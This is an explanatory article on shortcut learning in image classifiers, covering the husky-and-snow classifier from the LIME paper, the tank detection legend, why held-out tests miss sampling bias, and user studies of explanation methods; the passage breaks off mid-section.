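# The Husky-and-Snow Classifier and the Tank Detection Legend

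## What a shortcut is and why a held-out test can miss it

The husky-and-snow classifier and the tank detection legend are two well-known stories from machine learning, in which programs work out their rules from examples. Both are about an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into classes. In each story, the classifier answers correctly for a reason unrelated to the animal or vehicle its makers wanted it to recognise. Teachers and journalists tell the stories as warnings against trusting a good test score.

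Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves so that they could test a method for explaining predictions. They chose the training photographs by hand so that snow would indicate the answer. In the husky story, the flaw is instead discovered by accident. Researchers train a neural network (a program made of many simple units whose connections change during training), and it does well. Then somebody notices that the wolves in the photographs stand on snow and the dogs on grass, and that the network's answers depend on the ground.

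In the tank story, an army wants a neural network that can find tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photograph a forest with and without tanks and train the network on half of the pictures, and it classifies the other half without a mistake. The army then tries it on its own photographs, where it does no better than chance. Eventually someone notices that all the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all the pictures without them on cloudy days (some versions reverse this), so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Nobody has found a source for any of this. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, describes a search of more than five years that found only secondary accounts citing one another, and concludes that the events probably never happened.

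### How researchers train and test a classifier

A classifier is a formula that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the pixels of a photograph into a class. Training involves running labelled photographs through the formula and adjusting the weights to bring its answers closer to the labels, which are the correct classes, usually supplied by a person. No one tells the program what a tank is. As Steinmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey of the field, the program receives images and labels but no instructions on how to solve the task, so it can use any regularity that lowers the error count.

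A perfect score on the training photographs therefore proves very little, because a program with enough weights could in effect store every photograph with its label. This is an extreme case of overfitting. An overfitted program has learned the peculiarities of its training examples, so it performs worse even on other examples from the same collection.

Researchers usually check a classifier with a held-out test. They shuffle the collection, train on one part, and measure the classifier on the part they set aside. As Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, shuffling means that the training and test examples come from the same distribution. Luck aside, both parts contain the same mix of subjects, backgrounds, cameras and light, so the held-out score is a fair estimate of how the classifier would do on more photographs from that source.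 Estimating how it would do on photographs from elsewhere requires an independent test, on examples collected separately, at another time or place. In the tank story, the researchers ran a held-out test and the army ran an independent one.

The two tests can give different results because a collection is rarely a fair sample of the cases the classifier will meet. A systematic difference between the collected examples and those cases is called sampling bias. In the story, the collection shows tanks in only one kind of weather, although an army meets them in all kinds. The weather is a confound, a property of the photographs that varies with the label because of how people collected them. It also offers a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in the situations the classifier is meant for.

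Other authors define these terms slightly differently. Geirhos and colleagues call the decision rule the shortcut, and whatever the rule uses a "shortcut feature". Steinmann and colleagues would reserve "confounder" for its meaning in causal analysis, a common cause of two things. In the tank story that would be the photographer's schedule, since the choice of day determined both whether a tank was present and what the sky looked like. They also note that a misleading correlation need not come from the sampling. Waterbirds do spend more time near water than landbirds, so a classifier could rely on the background even if the bird photographs were chosen at random. Tanks have no such link to sunshine, so the correlation in the tank story comes entirely from how the photographs were collected.

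### A table with two empty cells

Suppose that the collection holds 200 photographs, which fall by label and weather as follows.

| | Sunny | Cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 100 | 0 |
| No tank | 0 | 100 |

One possible rule is to answer "tank" when there is a tank in the picture. Another is to answer "tank" when the sun is out. Both rules give the right answer on all 200 photographs. However the photographs are shuffled and split, both rules are also right on the held-out half, because every photograph in it comes from one of the two filled cells. Holding back more photographs, repeating the split a hundred times, or taking ten thousand more pictures on the same schedule would not distinguish the two rules.

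Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) generalize this argument in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They consider all classifiers whose error on the collection's distribution is at most some small number ε. If error means the share of wrong answers, any two of these classifiers disagree on at most a share 2ε of the photographs, because at least one is wrong wherever they disagree. Held-out examples therefore give almost no reason to prefer either. For the two tank rules, ε is zero, so they never disagree on the collection's photographs. In the paper's example, cows appear on grass and camels on sand, and the label of a single picture of a cow in the desert would show whether to classify by the animal or the background.

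A photograph from an empty cell can similarly distinguish the tank rule from the sunshine rule. The tank rule labels a tank under cloud "tank", while the sunshine rule labels it "no tank". But two mixed rules also fit the filled cells. One labels a photograph "tank" only if there is a tank and the sun is out, and the other does so if either is true. Telling all four rules apart takes a photograph from each empty cell. The table below compares them with the stored list of training photographs, which is the overfitting case.

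| Rule for answering "tank" | Training photographs | Held-out photographs | Tank under cloud | Sunny, no tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a tank | right | right | right | right |
| It is sunny | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| There is a tank and it is sunny | right | right | wrong | right |
| There is a tank or it is sunny | right | right | right | wrong |
| The stored list says so | right | a guess | a guess | a guess |

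If the army's new photographs fill all four cells evenly, the sunshine rule gets half of them right, which matches the coin-toss result in the story. The mixed rules would get three quarters right, which could easily be mistaken for the score of a mediocre tank detector. An independent test can expose the sunshine rule only if it includes photographs of tanks in cloudy weather or of sunny scenes without tanks. If a second team also photographed tanks only in sunshine and empty scenes only under cloud, the sunshine rule would still get a perfect score, even though the new photographs were collected separately.

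### Which rule comes out of training

More than one rule fits the photographs, but training has to end with one. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on pictures of stars and moons in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location or a count of white pixels would each have separated the classes. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when location no longer matched the class.

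Lee and colleagues tested the case of the two empty cells. They took a standard set of composite pictures, with waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land, and removed every bird on the unusual background from the training data. A classifier trained on the rest in the ordinary way was right on 60.5% of test pictures on average, but on only 7.0% in the worst of the four cells, where guessing would have scored 50%. Confusing the two kinds of bird would not produce an error rate as high as 93%, so the classifier was using the background to choose its answer in that cell.

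A classifier may learn the background instead of the bird partly because a stretch of water is easier to pick out than a type of bird. Steinmann and colleagues report that classifiers tend to learn whichever feature is easier, and also whichever is less noisy, though they cite work in which a classifier learned the shortcut even though it wasn't easier. Noise also matters to how a shortcut is defined. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core feature and a spurious feature, and requires that the spurious one add information about the label beyond what the core one provides during training, but add none once the classifier is in use. Read strictly, this definition excludes the table of 200 photographs, where the presence of a tank already determines the label and the weather adds nothing. It does fit the likelier situation in which branches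 hide most of the tank, the visible pixels leave some doubt about the label, and the brightness of the picture removes that doubt.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) mathematically analyses a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of correcting a network's weights in small steps. The true rule is an exclusive-or (yes if exactly one of two inputs is on), and a simpler feature also tracks the label. When that feature's correlation with the label is as strong as it can be, the feature inevitably dominates. The theorem covers only this rule, which no weighted sum of the inputs can express, so it is weak evidence about photographs of forests.

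Researchers who expect a shortcut now often build the cells into their tests. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) labels every example by its class and by whether the confound is present, and calls each combination a group, which is the same as a cell of the table. In robotics, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes training a robot on instructions that are each paired with their own irrelevant visual cue, then testing it with the pairs crossed. The main measure is how often the robot attempts the task associated with the cue instead of the one in the instruction.

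### Overfitting and sampling bias

Geirhos and colleagues arrange these rules as nested sets. Of all possible rules, some fit the training examples; of these, some also fit held-out examples; and of these, some still work when the data change. The held-out test reveals overfitting before the classifier leaves the laboratory. The stored list has no entry for a new photograph, so the classifier guesses and its score drops to about 50%. The sunshine rule passes that test and fails only on photographs from an empty cell.

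Overfitting and sampling bias need different remedies. More photographs from the same source usually reduce overfitting, because the peculiarities of single pictures stop being useful when there are many pictures to fit. They don't reduce sampling bias, because every new photograph from that source will share it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that tellers of the tank story sometimes confuse the two faults. In some tellings the network already fails on held-out photographs, which overfitting would explain without any difference in the weather.

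In the same paper as the husky classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues measured the gap between held-out and independent scores on real data. They trained a text classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in 20 newsgroups, a collection of posts from internet discussion groups. It scored 94.0% on held-out messages. They also tested it on web pages they had gathered separately, 819 about each subject, and it scored 57.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Features unrelated to religion partly explain the drop. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

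The researchers then removed many such features by hand and trained the classifier again. Its held-out score fell to 88.6%, but its score on the web pages rose to 69.0%. Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by held-out accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. Even the cleaned classifier scored almost twenty points lower on the web pages than on the held-out test, presumably because web pages differ from newsgroup messages in more than a few stray words.

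## How the husky and wolf classifier was built

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to find out whether LIME, their method for explaining a single prediction, would help people notice a faulty classifier. They needed a classifier whose fault they knew in advance, so they introduced the misleading feature themselves in an experiment with photographs, whereas the misleading words in the newsgroup experiment were already in the posts.

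The researchers wrote that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally". They chose 20 photographs of wolves and huskies by hand, so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They then passed the photographs through the first part of Inception, an image-recognition network that Google had already trained on another task. Its internal outputs, known as pretrained features, became the inputs to a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. On 60 more photographs, the new classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow "(or light background at the bottom)" and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

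That sentence appears in both the version of the paper the authors first posted, in February 2016, and the one they presented at a conference that August. Both versions give the same account of the 20 photographs, the features and the 60 further images, so retellings in which the researchers discover the flaw by accident can't have come from an early draft.

### What the first layer of Inception computes

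Ribeiro and colleagues cite the version of Inception described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014). It has 22 layers with adjustable weights and sorts colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 classes. Siberian husky and Eskimo dog are separate classes, so the complete network had to tell very similar dogs apart. The husky and wolf classifier used almost none of that ability, because its features came from the first layer and the pooling step right after it.

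The first layer is a convolution, which slides small filters across the picture. Each filter has a 7 by 7 grid of weights for each of the three colour channels. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values by the weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The 64 filters move two pixels at a time, and each produces a 112 by 112 grid of values. A max-pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, again moving two places at a time, which shrinks each grid to 56 by 56.

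The output is therefore 56 × 56 × 64 = 200,704 numbers per photograph, more than the 150,528 colour values in the photograph. Each number depends on a patch 11 pixels wide, about a twentieth of the photograph's width. A patch of that size can show some fur or snow, but is too small to show a whole wolf unless the wolf appears tiny in the photograph.

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) catalogues what the units in the first five layers of this network respond to. Most units in the first layer are either Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle, or colour-contrast detectors, which respond to a transition between near-opposite colours such as blue and yellow. No unit in that layer detects snow or dogs. Units that detect the absence of colour appear only in the fourth layer, and fur detectors and early head detectors only in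 the fifth.

A snowfield would still affect these numbers, because it has few edges and little colour contrast. Its brightness probably affects them too. A perfectly balanced edge filter gives zero on any even surface, bright or dark, but Olah and colleagues describe the first-layer filters in this network as "messy", and a filter whose weights don't quite cancel gives an output that varies with brightness. Each filter also produces a separate feature for each position in the picture, such as the bottom left or the top right. The logistic regression therefore received a coarse map of edges, colour and brightness.

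Ribeiro and colleagues may have used a newer version of Inception than the one they cite. In the version that Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) described in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, the first pooling step outputs 73 × 73 × 64 = 341,056 numbers. The argument below holds for either figure.

### Why fitting the 20 photographs proves nothing

A logistic regression gives each input number xᵢ a weight wᵢ and adds everything up, together with a constant b:

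z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The classifier converts the total, z, into a probability of "wolf", p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and labels the photograph "wolf" if p is above one half, which is exactly when z is positive. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Each photograph is a point in n-dimensional space, and the classifier divides that space with a flat boundary.

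When n is large and the photographs are few, such a boundary nearly always exists. Three points on a sheet of paper that don't lie on one line can be labelled "wolf" or "husky" in eight ways, and in each case a straight line can separate the wolves from the huskies. This can fail with four points. If the wolves are at two opposite corners of a square and the huskies at the other two, no straight line separates them. A flat boundary in n dimensions can separate n + 1 points under any labelling if the points are in general position. For three points this means that they don't share a line, for four that they don't share a plane, and so on.

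Nineteen dimensions are therefore enough to separate 20 photographs. Requiring a total of exactly +1 for each wolf and −1 for each husky gives 20 linear equations, one per photograph, with 20 unknowns: the 19 weights and the constant. If the photographs are in general position, these equations have a solution for any pattern of plus and minus signs. With 200,704 weights, there are far more unknowns than equations, so there are infinitely many solutions.

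Twenty photographs can be labelled in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. The classifier could fit every one of these labellings, including those assigned by coin toss. Even nine dimensions would be enough to fit exactly half of them. Some sets of photographs are exceptions, since no weights can fit two identical pictures with opposite labels, but 20 different photographs with 200,704 numbers each would rarely cause this kind of problem.

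A perfect score on the training set would not show whether the classifier uses snow, the animal or neither. The evidence for the snow rule is the classifier's behaviour on the 60 further photographs, which Ribeiro and colleagues describe in words without giving a score. They also do not report how many of the 60 showed a husky on snow or a wolf without it. Only those photographs could distinguish a rule based on snow from one based on the animal.

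### Why training favours the ground over the animal

Some of the infinitely many sets of weights that fit must rely on the animals, but training was unlikely to end on one of them, partly because each weight applies to a fixed place in the picture. A muzzle may be in the centre of one photograph and near the left edge of the next, so no single feature corresponds to muzzles in every photograph, while snow on the ground tends to cover the lower part of the frame.

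The size of the snowy area matters as well. Logistic regression software usually adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which stops them from growing without limit. Ribeiro and colleagues used this penalty for a logistic regression on product reviews elsewhere in the paper, though they give no settings for the husky classifier. Suppose that k features are each higher by an amount d in every wolf photograph than in every husky photograph. Giving all of them the same weight w separates the two animals' totals by kwd. To reach a gap of size G, the weight must be G/(kd), and the penalty is then proportional to

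k × (G/(kd))² = G² / (kd²).

The penalty is inversely proportional to the number of useful features and to the square of the difference. The lower half of the 56 by 56 grid contains 100,352 features. If, for illustration, snow changed about a tenth of them, or 10,000, and the shape of the ears changed 100 by the same amount, a rule based on the ears alone would have 100 times the penalty of one based on the ground alone. The rule with the smallest penalty would use both, but about 99% of the gap would come from the ground.

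Training without a penalty has the same tendency if all the weights start at zero. With equal numbers of wolves and huskies, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the difference between that feature's average value in the wolf photographs and its average value in the husky photographs. Features where large differences recur across photographs therefore get the largest weights from the start.

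This makes a background rule very likely when the ground always differs between the wolves and the huskies and the animals' position in the frame varies, though it doesn't guarantee one for every possible set of 20 photographs.

### Why "snow detector" is an interpretation

The authors chose the photographs so that snow predicted the label without exception in the training set. In a table of label and snow, like the table of label and weather in the tank story, the cells for a wolf without snow and a husky on snow would be empty. The authors also used features from the first pooling layer, which limited the classifier to adding up local edges and colours.

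Snow is pale, smooth and nearly colourless, and the classifier could have used any of these properties as evidence for a wolf. It could also have used the backgrounds of the husky photographs. If many of the huskies stood on grass, the classifier could have given negative weights to green or to the dense small edges of grass blades, and "not grass" would describe its rule as well as "snow" does. Any other difference between the two sets of photographs, such as how close the photographer stood, could have contributed too.

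"Why Should I Trust You?" says the classifier predicts wolf if there is snow "or light background at the bottom", which suggests that it may not be responding to snow specifically. A husky on pale sand or a white floor could be classified as a wolf, and a wolf on snow in deep shadow might be classified as a husky. People call the classifier a snow detector because they see snow in the pictures, but none of the 200,704 numbers specifically represents snow. Testing whether it detects snow or a light lower background would require photographs with only one of the two, such as pale ground without snow, dark snow, or snow only in the upper half.

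The experiment required a classifier that ignored the animal, so it hardly mattered whether the classifier responded to snow or to pale ground in general. The difference matters more for predicting the classifier's next mistake.

### A reconstruction at Utrecht University

For a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) later rebuilt the experiment with 15 photographs of each animal from Google Images, ten for training and five for testing. There was snow in the lower half of every wolf picture but of no husky picture. The original photographs weren't available, and van Busschbach found no parameter values for the logistic regression in the original paper, so this is a new classifier with the same design.

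Van Busschbach also used different features, shrinking each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and giving the logistic regression the raw colour values, which makes 49,152 numbers per picture. The thesis mistakenly describes the original features as coming from the "first soft-max layer" of Inception V3, whereas the original paper specifies the first max-pooling layer. The two layers are at opposite ends of the network. The soft-max layer outputs one probability for each of the 1,000 classes, so a classifier built on it would start from the network's predictions of what the picture shows.

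| | Ribeiro and colleagues | van Busschbach |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 20, chosen by hand | 20, chosen by hand |
| Features | first pooling layer of Inception | raw colour values |
| Numbers per photograph | 200,704 in the cited version | 49,152 |
| Further photographs | 60 | 10 with the same confound, and a husky on snow |
| Result | "wolf" for snow or a light background at the bottom | 7 of 10 right; "wolf" for the husky on snow |

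The new classifier labelled the husky on snow a wolf, as its design would lead one to expect. It got only seven of the ten test photographs right, mistaking two huskies for wolves and one wolf for a husky. Random guessing would get at least seven right about one time in six, and a rule based only on snow would have got all ten right, because snow still matched the label in the test set. The wolf photograph it got wrong had only a small patch of white at the bottom, and van Busschbach suggests that the two huskies had enough white in the right places to be classified as wolves. That would fit a rule about the amount and position of white better than a rule about snow.

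Van Busschbach also applied LIME to three predictions. For a wolf on snow, the most influential patches were mostly white and in the lower half of the image, but one was the wolf's brown leg. All the wolves in the collection were brown, and most had part of their body near that spot. So this classifier had learned something about the animals, but only as a brown area at a fixed place in the frame. That looks like overfitting to the ten wolves in the training set, whereas the reliance on white ground comes from the way van Busschbach chose the pictures. For the husky on snow, a white patch in the upper left also counted towards "wolf", probably because some of the training wolves had snow all around them.

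LIME marked nothing in an ordinary husky picture. The method hides patches by turning them grey, which can't add the white ground that the classifier seems to need to predict "wolf", so the prediction stayed "husky". "Husky" may have been little more than the default prediction for any picture without enough white.

### How often ordinary classifiers do this

Neither experiment can show how often classifiers trained on ordinary large collections rely on the background rather than the animal. In both, somebody removed every photograph that would have contradicted the snow rule. Huskies are sled dogs, so a large unfiltered collection would surely contain some on snow. If one photograph in twenty broke the pattern, the snow rule would be wrong on 5% of the training set, and training could reduce the classifier's errors by using the animal as well. Training on 20 photographs without exceptions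 can't show how far a particular classifier would then rely on the snow, which depends on its features, the number of exceptions and how it was trained.

The choice of features is unusual too. To build a good husky and wolf classifier, someone would normally use the later layers of a pretrained network or retrain the whole network. Either would give the classifier detectors for fur and heads. It could still learn a shortcut, as the waterbird classifier that Lee and colleagues trained in the ordinary way did when it relied on the background. But its training data also contained no exceptions to the match between animal and background, so we can't infer from it how often classifiers trained on unfiltered collections would do the same.

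To estimate the rate, researchers would need to collect a sample of classifiers trained for actual use and test each one on photographs that show every type of animal against every type of background.

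## How LIME pointed to the snow and what 27 students concluded

Ribeiro and colleagues built a classifier that labelled animals by the ground beneath them. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without and then with explanations from LIME. How LIME produces these explanations affects what the students could learn from them.

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means the method works with any classifier, because it only needs to run the classifier on new inputs and record the scores. "Local" means it explains one prediction at a time, so an explanation that is right for one photograph may be wrong for the next.

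### How LIME explains one photograph

LIME first cuts the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then makes many variants of the photograph, each with a random selection of superpixels painted grey, and runs the classifier on every variant to get its score for one class, such as "wolf". Finally, it fits a simple formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible:

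g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … + w_d z′_d

Here z′ⱼ is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if it is grey, and d is the number of patches. The weight wⱼ estimates how much the score rises when patch j is visible. LIME chooses the weights that make the following loss as small as possible:

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the variants z, and f(z) is the classifier's score for z. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) gives more weight to variants closer to the original photograph x. D measures distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

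An explanation with hundreds of weights would be unreadable, so LIME gives at most K patches a nonzero weight. Trying every set of K patches would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero, and then refits their weights by least squares. It displays the patches with the highest positive weights and greys out the rest of the picture. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained predictions of the complete Inception network, they set K to 10, and each explanation took about ten minutes.

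They also tested whether LIME finds the features a classifier actually uses. They trained text classifiers that could use at most ten words from any one product review, so they knew which words each classifier used. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words.

### A photograph with three patches

Suppose that LIME cuts a photograph of a husky into three superpixels: snow, head and body. The classifier's wolf score is 0.9 whenever the snow is visible and 0.1 whenever it is grey. The photograph has eight possible variants. The last column of the table gives the influence each variant would have under the LIME software's default settings, calculated with the formula in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021).

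| Visible patches | Wolf score | Influence on the fit |
|---|---|---|
| snow, head, body | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| snow, head | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| snow, body | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| head, body | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| snow | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| head | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| body | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| none | 0.1 | 0.0003 |

The formula 0.1 + 0.8 × snow + 0 × head + 0 × body matches all eight scores exactly, so its loss is zero. Any other choice of weights gives a higher loss. LIME would therefore display the snow and grey out the dog.

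Leaving out the constant of 0.1 would change the weights slightly. Ribeiro and colleagues write their formula without a constant, but the software that Garreau and Mardaoui describe includes one. If all eight variants counted equally, the best fit without a constant would give the snow 0.85 and the head and body 0.05 each, because the weights alone would have to account for the score of 0.1 when the snow is hidden.

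Real classifiers rarely depend on a single patch. Suppose the snow falls into two of a photograph's dozens of superpixels. One classifier gives a score of 0.9 if either snow patch is visible, and another does so only if both are. LIME would give each snow patch a weight of about 0.4 in both cases, so the displayed picture would look the same for two different rules. Garreau and Mardaoui derive a more general result for detectors that respond only when a whole shape is visible. If the shape is spread over p patches, each gets a weight of roughly 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. With five patches, each would get about a sixteenth of the weight that a single patch would get, which might be too small to notice.

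This kind of explanation shows where the evidence is, but the viewer has to work out why that place matters. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction by the method's inventors, includes a photograph of a tree frog for which Inception's second guess was "pool table". LIME highlighted patches of the photograph, but it was the inventors who suggested that the frog's eyes and hands resemble billiard balls.

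### What painting snow grey changes

Painting a snowy patch grey removes the snow, but it also darkens the patch and lowers the picture's overall brightness. If the wolf score then falls, any of these changes could be the reason.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain the predictions of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no patch stands out. A classifier that responds to overall brightness also uses a property of the whole picture, but in a photograph of an animal on snow, most of the brightness is in the snow, so LIME would give a clear but misleading answer.

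For example, a classifier's wolf score could simply be the average brightness of the picture, measured from 0 for black to 1 for white. In one photograph, snow with a brightness of 0.9 covers half of the frame, the animal's head covers a tenth, and its body covers two fifths. The head and body both have a brightness of 0.4, so the wolf score is 0.65. If LIME hides patches by painting them a grey of 0.5, hiding the snow lowers the score by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.20, while hiding the head raises it by 0.01 and hiding the body raises it by 0.04. LIME would give the snow a weight of 0.20 and the animal small negative weights, and display only the snow. Yet the score doesn't depend on whether the bright area is snow or where it is in the frame, and a wolf under a white sky of the same size and brightness would get the same score.

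Painting the dog white is one way to separate these possibilities. The wolf score should rise if overall brightness matters and stay about the same if only the ground matters. LIME doesn't make this comparison, because it uses one kind of fill throughout an explanation.

The choice of fill can also change which patches LIME marks. When van Busschbach explained the same wolf photograph with black fill instead of grey, the highest weights moved to different patches, although the result still pointed to the snow. Garreau and Mardaoui write that the image software fills a hidden patch with its own average colour by default. They note that a patch's weight can then be close to zero even if the patch matters, because the fill may look too much like what it replaces. A patch of snow filled with its average colour still looks like snow, so anyone who repeated the husky demonstration with the default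 fill might find that hiding the snow hardly changes the score.

LIME greys out patches at random, so its explanations also vary by chance. Van Busschbach used 5,000 variants of each photograph and still got slightly different explanations with different random seeds, though they marked roughly the same area. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the weights converge as the number of variants grows. But the number their theorem requires increases with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so the theorem offers little assurance for a picture with about a hundred superpixels and the software's default of 1,000 variants.

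None of this undermines the husky demonstration, because the researchers already knew that snow on the ground predicted the label. It matters more to someone who has only the explanation to rely on.

### The experiment

The 27 subjects had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted people who knew that a classifier can rely on a correlation that won't hold elsewhere. Each student saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow, which the classifier labelled "husky", and a husky on snow, which it labelled "wolf".

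The researchers asked each student whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart. They then showed the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and asked the questions again. Three evaluators independently read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier might be using.

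| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The 12 students who named snow or the background at the start did so without LIME's help, although all of them also suggested other patterns. The selection of photographs made this possible, because a rule based on snow accounts for all ten predictions, while a rule based on the animal accounts for only eight. Both errors come from combinations of animal and background the researchers had excluded from the training set, so a student could work out the rule by comparing the mistakes with the correct predictions.

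An ordinary held-out test would have contained no such exceptions, and so no revealing mistakes. The experiment doesn't show what the students would have concluded from ten correct predictions, with or without LIME.

The experiment also lacked a control group that looked at the ten photographs twice without explanations. Some of those students would probably have noticed the snow on the second look. Asking students the same questions again right after giving them new material also suggests that their first answers need changing.

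Another weakness is that the students never saw a sound classifier. LIME's patchy pictures might make people suspicious of any classifier, good or bad. A useful explanation should lower trust in a classifier that relies on snow and preserve it in one that relies on the animal, but the researchers measured only the first effect.

Naming snow also takes less thought than deciding whether to trust the classifier. When little but snow remains visible in a picture, a student who names snow may only be describing the picture. Deciding whether to trust the classifier also requires realizing that snow won't always accompany wolves. The totals show that naming snow and distrusting the classifier didn't always go together. After the explanations, three students trusted the classifier but only two had failed to name snow or the background, so at least one student named it and trusted the classifier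 anyway. Before the explanations, 17 students distrusted the classifier and 12 named snow, so at least five distrusted it for some other reason.

### Whether the changes could be chance

McNemar's exact test is the proper test for answers given twice by the same people, and it uses only those who changed their answers. If the explanations made no difference and people changed their answers at random, changes in either direction would be equally likely. The test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

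Ribeiro and colleagues report only totals, which don't show how many students changed in each direction. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three, so at least seven students stopped trusting it. At most, all ten stopped and three others started. No more than two students can have stopped mentioning snow, because only two failed to name it at the end. The two-sided probabilities for every possible split are below.

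| Outcome | Changed in the expected direction | Changed in the other direction | Probability if changes were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped trusting | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| | 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| | 10 | 3 | 0.092 |
| Began to name snow | 13 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| | 14 | 1 | 0.001 |
| | 15 | 2 | 0.002 |

The increase in students who named snow is very unlikely to be due to chance. Chance is harder to rule out for the fall in trust, which is statistically significant at the 0.05 level only if at most one student began to trust the classifier after seeing the explanations. That seems likely, because pictures of isolated snow patches give little reason to start trusting it. But even a significant result can't show whether LIME caused the change or whether students changed their answers because they looked again or were asked the same question twice.

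Ribeiro and colleagues call the sample small. Their experiments with newsgroup posts are better evidence that explanations help. In one, 100 people in each condition compared explanations from the original text classifier and the cleaned one, then chose which classifier would do better in the real world. The participants knew something about religion but weren't machine learning experts. They were good at picking the better classifier with both LIME and a simpler explanation method, and they did better when the researchers chose a varied set of examples instead of a random one. Participants in an earlier study by another group had overlooked the problems in these posts even after examining many of a classifier's mistakes.

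Participants in the comparison, however, knew that one of the two classifiers was better. Text explanations also contain the offending word, so someone who reads that "Posting" counts towards atheism can see at once that something is wrong, whereas a person looking at a patch of a photograph must first decide what in it matters.

### A larger experiment with a control group

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, studied the husky and wolf problem again with 242 online participants and similar photographs. They criticised the earlier experiment for lacking a control with uninformative explanations, which would have shown whether people simply pay more attention when given something extra to look at.

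They measured whether people could predict the classifier's answers instead of asking about trust. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions and then guessed its answers for seven new photographs without seeing any explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, so someone who just identified the animal would guess its answer correctly about half of the time. While studying the photographs, one group saw only the predictions. Another saw maps of the visually striking parts of each photograph, which had nothing to do with the classifier. Six other groups each saw heat maps from a different explanation method.

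| Shown with the study photographs | Correct after 5 photographs | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Predictions and an unrelated map | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

Participants who saw explanations from the three methods in the table did significantly better than those who saw only predictions. The other three methods didn't produce a significant improvement. Each participant saw only one kind of material, so the difference can't come from a second look or a repeated question. It can't come from extra attention either, because the unrelated maps brought no improvement. Colin and colleagues didn't test LIME, but Occlusion similarly covers parts of the picture and records how the score changes. These results are good evidence that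 explanations can help people learn that a classifier uses the background.

The same six methods were less successful on another task, in which Colin and colleagues used two kinds of fox that a standard image classifier often confuses. None of the methods helped participants predict the classifier's answers. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps showed people where to look but not what to look for. A map that marks an animal's ears doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour matters, whereas anyone can tell snow from grass once a map marks the ground. In support of this explanation, they found that the methods were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. The husky and wolf problem is therefore an easy case for such methods, because the shortcut is large, visible and easy to name.

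### Whether people find a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, treated whether an explanation marks a shortcut and what people do about it as separate questions. They pasted birds onto pictures of sky and dogs onto pictures of bamboo forest, then trained a classifier on the combined images. It was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal. Most of the explanation methods they tested, including LIME, gave much of the weight to the background.

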